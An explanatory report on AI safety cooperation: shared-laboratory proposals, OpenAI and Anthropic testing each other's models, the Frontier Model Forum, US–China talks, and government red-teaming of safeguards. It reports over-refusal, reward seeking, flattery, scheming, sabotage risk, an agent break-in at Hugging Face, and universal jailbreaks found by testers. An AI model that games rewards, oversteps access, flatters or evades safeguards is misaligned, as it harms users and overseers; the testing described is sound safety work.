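The most ambitious proposals are for a shared laboratory, usually called a "CERN for AI". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, and it now has about 25 member states. Its budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. Each member pays a share based on its national income, so Germany pays about a fifth, but each has one vote on the governing council. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available.

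CERN employs a few thousand people, but more than 10,000 other scientists who work for universities and institutes elsewhere also use its machines. They come because no country has a comparable collider and because they can publish what they find.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is organized differently. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement in 2006. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each, mostly in kind, by making components and shipping them to the site. Governments like this because the money goes to their own industries, which learn how to build fusion reactors. But it makes the project very hard to manage, because factories on different continents have to make parts that fit together exactly. Engineers found that sections of the reactor's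 steel vessel did not match their specified dimensions, and that some cooling pipes had cracked.

ITER's 2006 plan estimated that construction would cost about €5 billion and that the machine would first operate in 2016. Cost estimates have since passed €20 billion, and the plan announced in 2024 has research operations starting in 2034. Payment in kind doesn't explain all of the added cost and delay, because the machine is also the first of its type. The arrangement may also have helped ITER survive politically, because a partner that makes essential parts is difficult to expel. Russia stayed in the project after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, whereas CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024.

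### Would a CERN for AI work?

European proposals use the name "CERN for AI" for several things. In 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a body that would give academics more computing power and data so they could use AI in their own research. Critics quoted in Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a ‘CERN for AI’* (2024) called the plan too narrow, too dispersed across Europe and vague about its budget. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence* lists the advisers' plan alongside a long-standing "AI moonshot" proposal from a confederation of European AI laboratories. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. She presented it as a way for Europe to lead in AI innovation, according to *CERN for AI*,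 a report from the European think tank CFG.

CFG wants the laboratory to invent AI that people can trust, and argues that Europe cannot leave this to foreign companies or rely on regulation alone. Its blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, also presents the laboratory as a remedy for Europe's fragmented markets and weak venture capital. These aims may conflict, because a laboratory that caught up with the leading developers would become another competitor, with the same reasons to keep its best methods secret.

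The analogy with CERN breaks down first on cost. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, CFG estimated that a laboratory able to compete with leading companies by 2026 would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, at no more than five sites. Analysts expected each chip to cost $60,000 or more, so the chips alone would cost at least $12 billion, several times CERN's annual budget. An AI laboratory would also have to replace much of its hardware every few years to keep up, whereas CERN's main collider runs in a tunnel dug in the 1980s. International science projects can also run late, as ITER has by 18 years. Since the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year, a laboratory that opened just two years late would face training costs about twelve times higher than it had planned for.

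CERN also has no commercial rivals, because its discoveries about particles cannot be sold. The most advanced AI systems earn their owners a great deal of money, so private companies can outbid a public laboratory for staff and chips. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), AI professors Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens still favour a single research centre over scattered investments in computing, and warn governments not to dilute CERN's model of independence, stability and collaboration. They are probably right that a scattered network would not attract the same people. But the main reason CERN's model is hard to copy is the commercial value of AI research, which a central site would not reduce.

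CERN's rule on publication would also have to change, because a paper on how to remove a model's safeguards could help someone build a weapon, unlike a paper on a new particle. An AI laboratory would need to keep some of its findings secret, and members would then argue about who may see them. A government might refuse to pay for results that another member could use against it. CERN's origins were more political than its reputation suggests. Seifert writes in *All sounds good except when you look* that physicists had struggled to win support for a shared accelerator until France, which wanted to become a nuclear power, took up the idea.

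A laboratory devoted only to safety would avoid some of these problems. It would not need to train the world's best model, so it could cost much less, and developers would have less reason to see it as a rival. Ho and colleagues, who called this design an AI Safety Project, worried that it would lack access to leading models and draw safety researchers away from the companies. However, the laboratory could examine the internals of open-weight models without anyone's permission, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus estimates that these are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Open-weight models would work well for studying how to remove dangerous knowledge, but less well for studying how models hide their intentions, since a new kind of concealment may appear first in a system that only its developer can examine.

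Joint appointments on CERN's model might ease the second worry. Engineers could spend part of the year on a joint experiment while still employed by a developer, which might then be quicker to adopt a method its own staff had helped test. The developer would have to let them discuss their work with competitors, though, which many companies would resist. Funding people from other fields, as the Alignment Project does, avoids the problem by adding researchers.

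Some proposals would move all of the most advanced AI development into one international body. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to build such systems. Member states would enforce a ban on everyone else and share the benefits. This would end the race between companies and let safety researchers work alongside developers with full access to the leading models. But most of MAGIC's effect would come from the ban, which governments would need inspectors to enforce, so it would be mainly a treaty and only secondarily a research collaboration. It would also concentrate enormous power in whoever controlled the laboratory, and a single theft could undo it. The Soviet Union rejected the terms when the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed international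 ownership of dangerous nuclear activities in 1946, and AI developers and their home governments have at least as much to give up.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Companies can also share research without a new institution. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All these models were already public, so the exercise could not have delayed a release. Each company relaxed some of its models' external filters to keep the filters from interfering with the tests.

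OpenAI (2025) put the Claude models through four groups of tests. The first group tested whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. In one task, the model had to keep a password secret while the user tried to extract it with tricks, such as asking for a poem whose first letters spelled it out. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. In another test, Opus 4 recognised an attack and wrote that it should return nothing, but printed the password in its explanation.

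The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, although part of the gap in one scenario came from errors by the automatic grader. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more facts. In the tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Reasoning before answering did not always help, and Opus 4 did worse with it.

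Anthropic focused on how models behave in simulated situations involving misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and even gave detailed instructions for making drugs. The Claude models were more cautious, but they too regularly flattered users and sometimes confirmed users' delusions.

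The scores are not a fair ranking of the models. OpenAI had built some of its tests by having people search for prompts that defeated its own models, and it then gave the same prompts to Claude. Claude's good results on these tests are therefore not surprising, since it may have had different weaknesses that nobody had looked for. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned readers against sweeping conclusions. A rival's tests are still useful because rivals test for different problems. For example, Anthropic had scenarios on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", which OpenAI said went beyond the areas it prioritised.

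OpenAI described few changes it would make in response to the results. It wrote that Anthropic had found problems OpenAI was already working on, and that GPT-5, released earlier that month, flattered users less, made up fewer facts and was harder to misuse. These improvements came at least partly from OpenAI's own training technique, so the exchange mostly confirmed existing plans. OpenAI did promise more research on deception and power-seeking, and it asked for standard testing software to make another exchange easier. Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test environments for other models, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. Petri would help with standardisation, whether or not the exchange prompted its release.

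Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* notes that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its models soon after the tests, in a dispute over the terms of use. A company that relies on a competitor for access to models can lose that access for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Papers by authors from several companies

Individual researchers can also cooperate more loosely, by writing papers together without involving their institutions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December, has seven authors. Teun van der Weij and three others work at Apollo, and the rest work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper studies reinforcement learning, the training by reward that can teach a model to exploit loopholes. This training can also strengthen traits that nobody meant to reward, if those traits tend to accompany success. For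 example, a model that pays close attention to how its work will be graded may score well on many tasks, and training would then strengthen that attention.

The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for separately measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. This could matter to every developer, because varied training is also a natural way to make a model more capable. If the prediction holds up, engineers could look for the pressure that produces a bad trait and change it, instead of trying to remove the trait afterwards.

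According to a note on the paper, the research agenda and broader judgments are those of Apollo's authors and do not necessarily reflect the views of the other authors or their employers. So the paper is evidence that staff at competing companies can do technical work together, but not that the companies have agreed to act on it.

Cooperation with a developer can also make possible experiments that outsiders could not do alone. In July 2026 Apollo and OpenAI published a study of versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which only OpenAI had. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted, which suggests that training had taught them to seek reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers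 publish versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. One attempt on a different model, done during a training course, does not refute the original finding. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment on o3, so other researchers will have trouble finding out why the results differ.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit founded in July 2023, gives competing developers a private way to exchange information that is too sensitive to publish. In June 2026, its director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). All of the member companies signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

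Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that covers three kinds of information. Members can report vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak, and threats, such as a group trying to steal a model. They can also warn one another about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so an early warning could let several companies fix the same weakness before it is widely known. Sharing is voluntary and began with a narrow range of risks to national security and public safety.

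A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It did not give the number of reports or an example of a flaw fixed as a result. A public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but the Forum could publish totals without that risk. The text of the agreement is also private, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how members would enforce it, as a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out. The commenter also thinks a private channel could encourage companies to share safety research that they would be embarrassed to publish.

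The Frontier Model Forum's members include no Chinese or European developers. The Forum planned to begin sharing with some other advanced AI companies, and it may find the legal problems harder than the technical ones. In a May 2026 brief on sharing information about incidents, it called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information responsibly (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

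Competition law is one reason for caution, because American and European law forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition. The Forum says its procedures are designed to comply. Exchanging details of a jailbreak should rarely be a problem. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. American law also treats genuine joint research fairly leniently. Courts weigh its benefits against any harm to competition, and partners who notify the government in advance face smaller damages if they lose an antitrust case.

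The risk of breaking competition law grows when technical talks turn into agreements about products. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million because, in technical meetings with Daimler, they had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could similarly agree on a weak safeguard, and enforcing competition law would then protect safety.

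Competition law could also prevent companies from jointly promising to delay new models until a safeguard was ready. Such a promise would restrict what each company sells, and good intentions might not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is dangerous. Developers that wanted to slow down together would probably need a government to authorise or order the delay.

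## Can the United States and China do AI safety science together?

A government that ordered its developers to wait would worry that foreign developers would carry on. Washington would worry mainly about developers in China, and Beijing about those in the United States. The two countries are also military rivals, so each has to consider whether joint research would make it safer or strengthen the other.

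### The case for

Supporters of cooperation mostly appeal to self-interest. Terrorists or criminals could use a capable model against either country. In *When Guardrails Become the Stakes*, Esposito (2026) writes that both governments want to stop non-state actors from releasing dangerous models, but he is less sure that this shared interest will lead to verifiable treaties.

Accidents also cross borders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports this account, which the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, gave to the UN Security Council in September.

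Some former American officials see the talks partly as a source of intelligence, arguing that discussing safety gives Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China would presumably learn similar things about the United States.

Shared methods could also make later agreements easier to reach. Scholefield and colleagues expect that checking compliance with any treaty would take international cooperation, because the supply chain for AI chips is global. If scientists from both countries had already settled how to measure the computing power behind a model, negotiators would not have to argue about it under pressure. Test-ban negotiators in the 1990s had a similar advantage because they could use a seismic network that already worked.

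Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. An accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues give this example in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) and suggest that states might similarly share a technique that reliably stopped AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval.

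In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make the more modest proposal that the two governments exchange technical best practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating over them as in arms control. The governments would not discuss export controls, open-source policy or access to American models.

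### The case against

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations does not expect Beijing to negotiate on AI safety in good faith. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that only a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure on export controls" would change China's calculations. On this view, the American lead in chips gives Washington leverage, and broad scientific cooperation would give up some of that leverage.

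Opponents of collaboration can point to distrust between the two countries. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models, partly through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reports that both countries are testing how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, potentially against each other. This makes it harder for either country to ask the other for restraint.

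Safety research can also improve a model's performance. For example, developers train models on human ratings of their answers to make them behave better, and this also makes the models more useful. A country that is behind might therefore gain more from joint work than the leader. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998, shows how hard it is to tell which country benefits more. Its researchers introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a major advance that developers everywhere could use, while its first director later founded a leading Chinese AI company.

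A government could also join talks mainly to delay new restrictions, or ask for concessions in return for continuing the talks. Xi Jinping's main requests when he visited Washington in September 2026 included looser chip controls. American officials could cite the talks as a reason to put off regulating their own companies.

Critics of the United States suspect it of using AI safety as an excuse to keep other countries behind. Pakistan, a founding member of a new AI organisation led by China, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". American export controls, whatever their merits, give that suspicion some basis. If a Chinese institute were asked to help define a dangerous level of capability, it would have to consider whether Washington might use the definition to justify further restrictions.

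These positions overlap more than their titles suggest, since even McGuire accepts a narrow dialogue. The practical question is which subjects the two countries could study together at acceptable risk.

### Which research is safest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues address this question by breaking the danger into four parts:

- Joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones.
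- It could help a rival catch up by giving it knowledge or resources it lacked.
- It could expose other national secrets. To estimate the damage an AI cyberattack might do, for example, researchers may need details of a country's power grid or communications.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software.

They then judge how serious each risk is in four fields of research.

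| Field | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

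Verification here means checking a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into a model or whether the developer trained it on a particular dataset. Evaluators look for things nobody knows yet, whereas the parties to a verification scheme can limit it to claims chosen in advance. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, allowed its members to fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

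Verification still carries some risk. Inspectors counting chips in a data centre might also see how its security works. A partner who helped design the counting device could build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as those for what a company's safety framework should contain or how the company should protect a model's weights. They score best because they mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form. The main danger is that governments sometimes promote standards that favour their own companies. American and Chinese developers have already made separate voluntary promises that experts could compare. By 2024 several leading American companies had published safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies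 had signed a set of commitments issued by a government think tank.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model, although partners who shared it might notice. General-purpose testing software is safer, and the British and Singaporean institutes already publish theirs. Evaluations pose a problem because elicitation techniques, which are used to find out what a model can do, may also make it more capable. For example, telling older models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks.

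The ratings are informed judgments, not measurements, and none is above "moderate". An intelligence official might well rate a joint test of hacking ability higher. Two of the paper's authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, so they have a stake in cooperation.

The paper deliberately leaves out the benefits, which matter a great deal when choosing a subject. A protocol is safe to share partly because neither side learns anything new from it. Verification is more promising, because it would be most valuable between governments that distrust each other. But methods for proving how a system will behave still don't work for language models or complex agents, and secure ways to measure chip use are at an early stage.

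### A reporting form and a biology test

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute agreed on a common form for reporting test results. Each would test its own country's models at home and send the other a form listing the model version, the number of attempts, how much text the model could process and whether its safeguards were on. If one institute reported how often an agent succeeds on a single attempt and the other reported how often it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, equally capable models would look very different, and each government might suspect a trick. Listing the number of attempts would prevent that misunderstanding.

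The form would not make any model more capable. It could help a rival a little if it required the exact prompts, but the institutes could instead report how long they had spent refining them. It would contain no test questions, so it would expose few secrets. One side might lobby for a format that made its models look better, but it could not use a form to damage the other's computers.

Suppose the institutes wanted to build and run a joint test of whether models can help someone make a biological weapon. The test would need questions that distinguish a model with practical skill from one that repeats textbooks. Specialists would write them using their knowledge of which steps amateurs usually fail at. A weapon-maker would want that knowledge, so the questions would be sensitive, and the answer key even more so.

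Testers would also need models with their safeguards turned off and the most effective known prompts for drawing out dangerous answers. Each institute would then be better able to draw such answers from the other's systems. Anyone trying to train a more dangerous model could use the test to measure progress. The United States and China have long accused each other of hiding military biology research, so officials on both sides would probably suspect hostile motives behind a request for details.

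However, the form has a serious weakness, because neither institute could tell whether the other had filled it in honestly. Research on verification would help. Early experiments suggest that a secure computing environment can run an evaluation while keeping the test data private. If engineers could make this work for advanced models, an institute might test a rival's model without revealing its test questions or receiving a copy of the model. Until then, the two countries could run joint tests on less sensitive subjects, such as whether models produce false or biased content, and each run its own biology tests.

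### What scientists already do together

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the leading foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors. These collaborators generally do not act for their governments.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are closer to diplomacy. Senior scientists from China and the West meet in private, much as scientists do at the Pugwash conferences, and then publish a joint statement. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao have been among the leading participants.

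At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, the participants asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing the following March they proposed five "red lines", under which AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously, or deceive their makers about their behaviour. In Venice in September 2024 they called for international funds for research on safety and verification, and for agreements on how to respond to emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025 they asked governments to require developers to show that their systems are safe before release, and repeated the call for red lines that others could check.

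The statements show that prominent scientists in both countries can agree on fairly specific dangers. But the signatories represent only themselves, and the statements don't bind any government or developer. The meetings also attract people who are already worried about AI, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other researchers in either country think. The meetings may be most useful for the contacts they create, if governments later want advice from people whom the other side knows.

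Chinese scientists also take part in the international assessments. China and the United States were among the 30 countries involved in the interim Safety Report of 2024. The UN Panel's two Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads a Shanghai AI institute, and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. They work alongside two Americans, even though the United States voted against appointing the Panel's members. Scientists from both countries also helped write the Singapore Consensus on research priorities.

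In *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai welcomes the Panel's findings and calls for more independent testing and a common channel for reporting incidents. It says relying on companies to assess themselves is "far from enough". Many Western evaluators would agree, though the centre also wants the Panel to look more closely at export controls.

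### Two separate networks

China is not a member of the Network, whose ten members test models together. Most of them are American allies, and one of CAISI's stated aims for the group is to counter "authoritarian influence", so China seems unlikely to be invited soon. The Network has tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese institute taking part.

China's nearest equivalent to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025 around the time of the Paris summit. It brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and gives foreign institutes a counterpart to talk to. It is less clear whether the association can commit the government or Chinese developers to anything.

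Evaluators can test many leading Chinese models without the developers' cooperation, because the weights are open. In 2025, CAISI tested several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and reported that they were easier to hijack than American ones. Chinese institutes cannot examine closed American models in the same depth. A joint exercise that gave both sides equal access would therefore require much more from American developers, who would probably resist.

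Beijing is also building its own coalition. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization a year later. Roytburg counts 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and writes that China promotes the organisation to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Its main appeal is access to the technology, which the Network does not offer. If the organisation later develops its own testing methods, countries could end up with two sets of results that they cannot compare.

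### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Leaders of the two countries first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and officials held a dedicated meeting in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute that meeting's lack of progress partly to the make-up of the delegations, and recommend that each side send both senior officials and technical experts. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

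At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the Trump administration and the Chinese government agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. The Next Web called President Trump's remarks about guardrails "a procedural signal" more than a policy announcement, but Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the summit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic.

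Officials then discussed AI during trade consultations in New York in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who met Vice Premier He Lifeng, said the United States had proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry described the discussion as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, apparently not counting the one in Geneva. That same week, President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

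As the leaders' Washington summit ended on 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement and urged both governments to get into the habit of talking before they needed to. That evening the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese one "in November".

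The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. It notes that the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. In public, the leaders sounded further apart. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi wanted AI to stay under human control.

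The next day Bessent said the two men had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the nuclear agreement of 2024. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. Nobody outside a military can currently check whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what the software proposed.

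So far the governments have announced a dialogue, an incident channel and two loosely worded understandings. None of these is publicly known to have produced a joint test, research programme or technical paper. Bessent and He, the trade negotiators handling AI, have the authority to make deals, but giving them both subjects means the next argument over tariffs or chips could interrupt the safety talks, much as the conflict over Ukraine ended most American work on nuclear security in Russia.

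Technical cooperation is most likely to start with the incident channel. Bucknall and colleagues consider incident standards one of the safer subjects because the two sides could agree on a definition without giving each other access to their models. They would need to decide what kind of event counts, how serious it must be, and who reports what to whom. Bessent's version covers threats to national security, so it might leave out an event like the break-in at Hugging Face, even though that break-in exposed a failure that Chinese developers could repeat.

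A channel also works only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular technical exchanges about small incidents might make a refusal less likely, because the people on both ends would know each other and have some practice using the channel. Each government would also depend on its developers to report incidents, since it could not warn the other about an incident it did not know of.

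## Do outside tests lead developers to fix their systems?

Tests by the American and British institutes have led to changes in several AI products, while the talks between Washington and Beijing have not visibly changed any. These changes are the most direct evidence that scientific collaboration affects what developers do, though most of that evidence comes from the developers.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

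In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI received early access, which helped its team learn how the system worked, and later tested the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

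The flaws looked harmless at first because OpenAI's other defences seemed to block any attack that used them. CAISI's team, which had experts in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents, then found an attack that got past those defences about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI's engineers initially thought the flaws were useless. OpenAI attributes that view to CAISI, and CyberScoop probably misread the OpenAI post it was summarising. The difference matters because, if OpenAI had already dismissed the flaws, it would probably have left them in place without CAISI's persistence.

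### Three months of attack and repair

UK AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse began in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. Someone planning a biological weapon would need a jailbreak of this kind to keep getting answers through the many steps involved.

OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, which helped them find weaknesses faster. OpenAI also switched off some defences, including its system for banning accounts, so the testers could examine the others separately.

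Teams from UK AISI and OpenAI met roughly once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI closed gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful content through without triggering moderation, corrected how it enforced its policies, and further trained its classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI writes that it "triaged" the reports and that some of them led to each kind of fix, so a few may have led to no change.

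By the end of testing, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. The testers kept their accounts only because OpenAI had disabled bans, so some of the flaws they found would have been much harder for a criminal to find.

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic published a parallel account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, on the same day, 12 September 2025. It describes how both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from jailbreaks. They had access to models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores, which helped them refine each attempt. The teams were in contact every day at critical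 times.

Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and improved its detection of disguised requests. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. This is probably the most substantial change in any of the published accounts, because a redesign can also stop similar attacks that nobody has tried yet. Anthropic does not say when it made the repairs. When it published its account, it was still using one of the reported jailbreaks to improve its defences.

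Anthropic also worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear weapons. Anthropic says it has deployed the classifier on Claude traffic and that early data suggest it works well. It also says it will share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers can copy it.

### Cases from 2026

In 2026, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI reports that it then updated the safeguards several times, but that a configuration problem in the version it provided kept UK AISI from checking the final set-up. OpenAI launched the model without UK AISI's confirmation that the updates worked. OpenAI did confirm that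 the launch version blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from its other external testing campaigns.

UK AISI also got past the safeguards of the next model, GPT-5.6. It found universal jailbreaks in every round of cyber testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's safety documentation. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

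OpenAI keeps using old findings. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure they no longer worked. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this large improvement to new training techniques, so outside findings may explain only a small part of it.

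METR's March 2026 test of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents also led to repairs. METR (2026) reported on 25 March that Anthropic had patched some of the vulnerabilities the test found, and that none severely undermined the company's main safety claims. Detailed public accounts of flaws and repairs mostly concern OpenAI and Anthropic, although UK AISI announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and safeguard testing with Microsoft in May 2026.

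### Correcting a risk report

A risk report is a developer's argument, with evidence, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed all or part of three such reports by Anthropic, looking for errors and weak reasoning rather than software flaws.

The first review examined the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might sabotage its developer's work or otherwise act against human intentions. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and let METR interview key employees. An early version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine minor and three significant issues, although METR had added some new ones. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

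In the second review, Anthropic sent METR its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, received a draft review on 25 February, and returned a revised report on 3 March. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the revisions removed two significant and six minor issues. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic's argument mostly considered misalignment caused by reinforcement learning, when other stages of training could also cause it.

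The objections that would have taken more resources to address remained. METR thought Opus 4.6 might recognise tests as artificial. It recommended that Anthropic investigate this and monitor nearly all use of its coding agent, Claude Code, instead of 10%.

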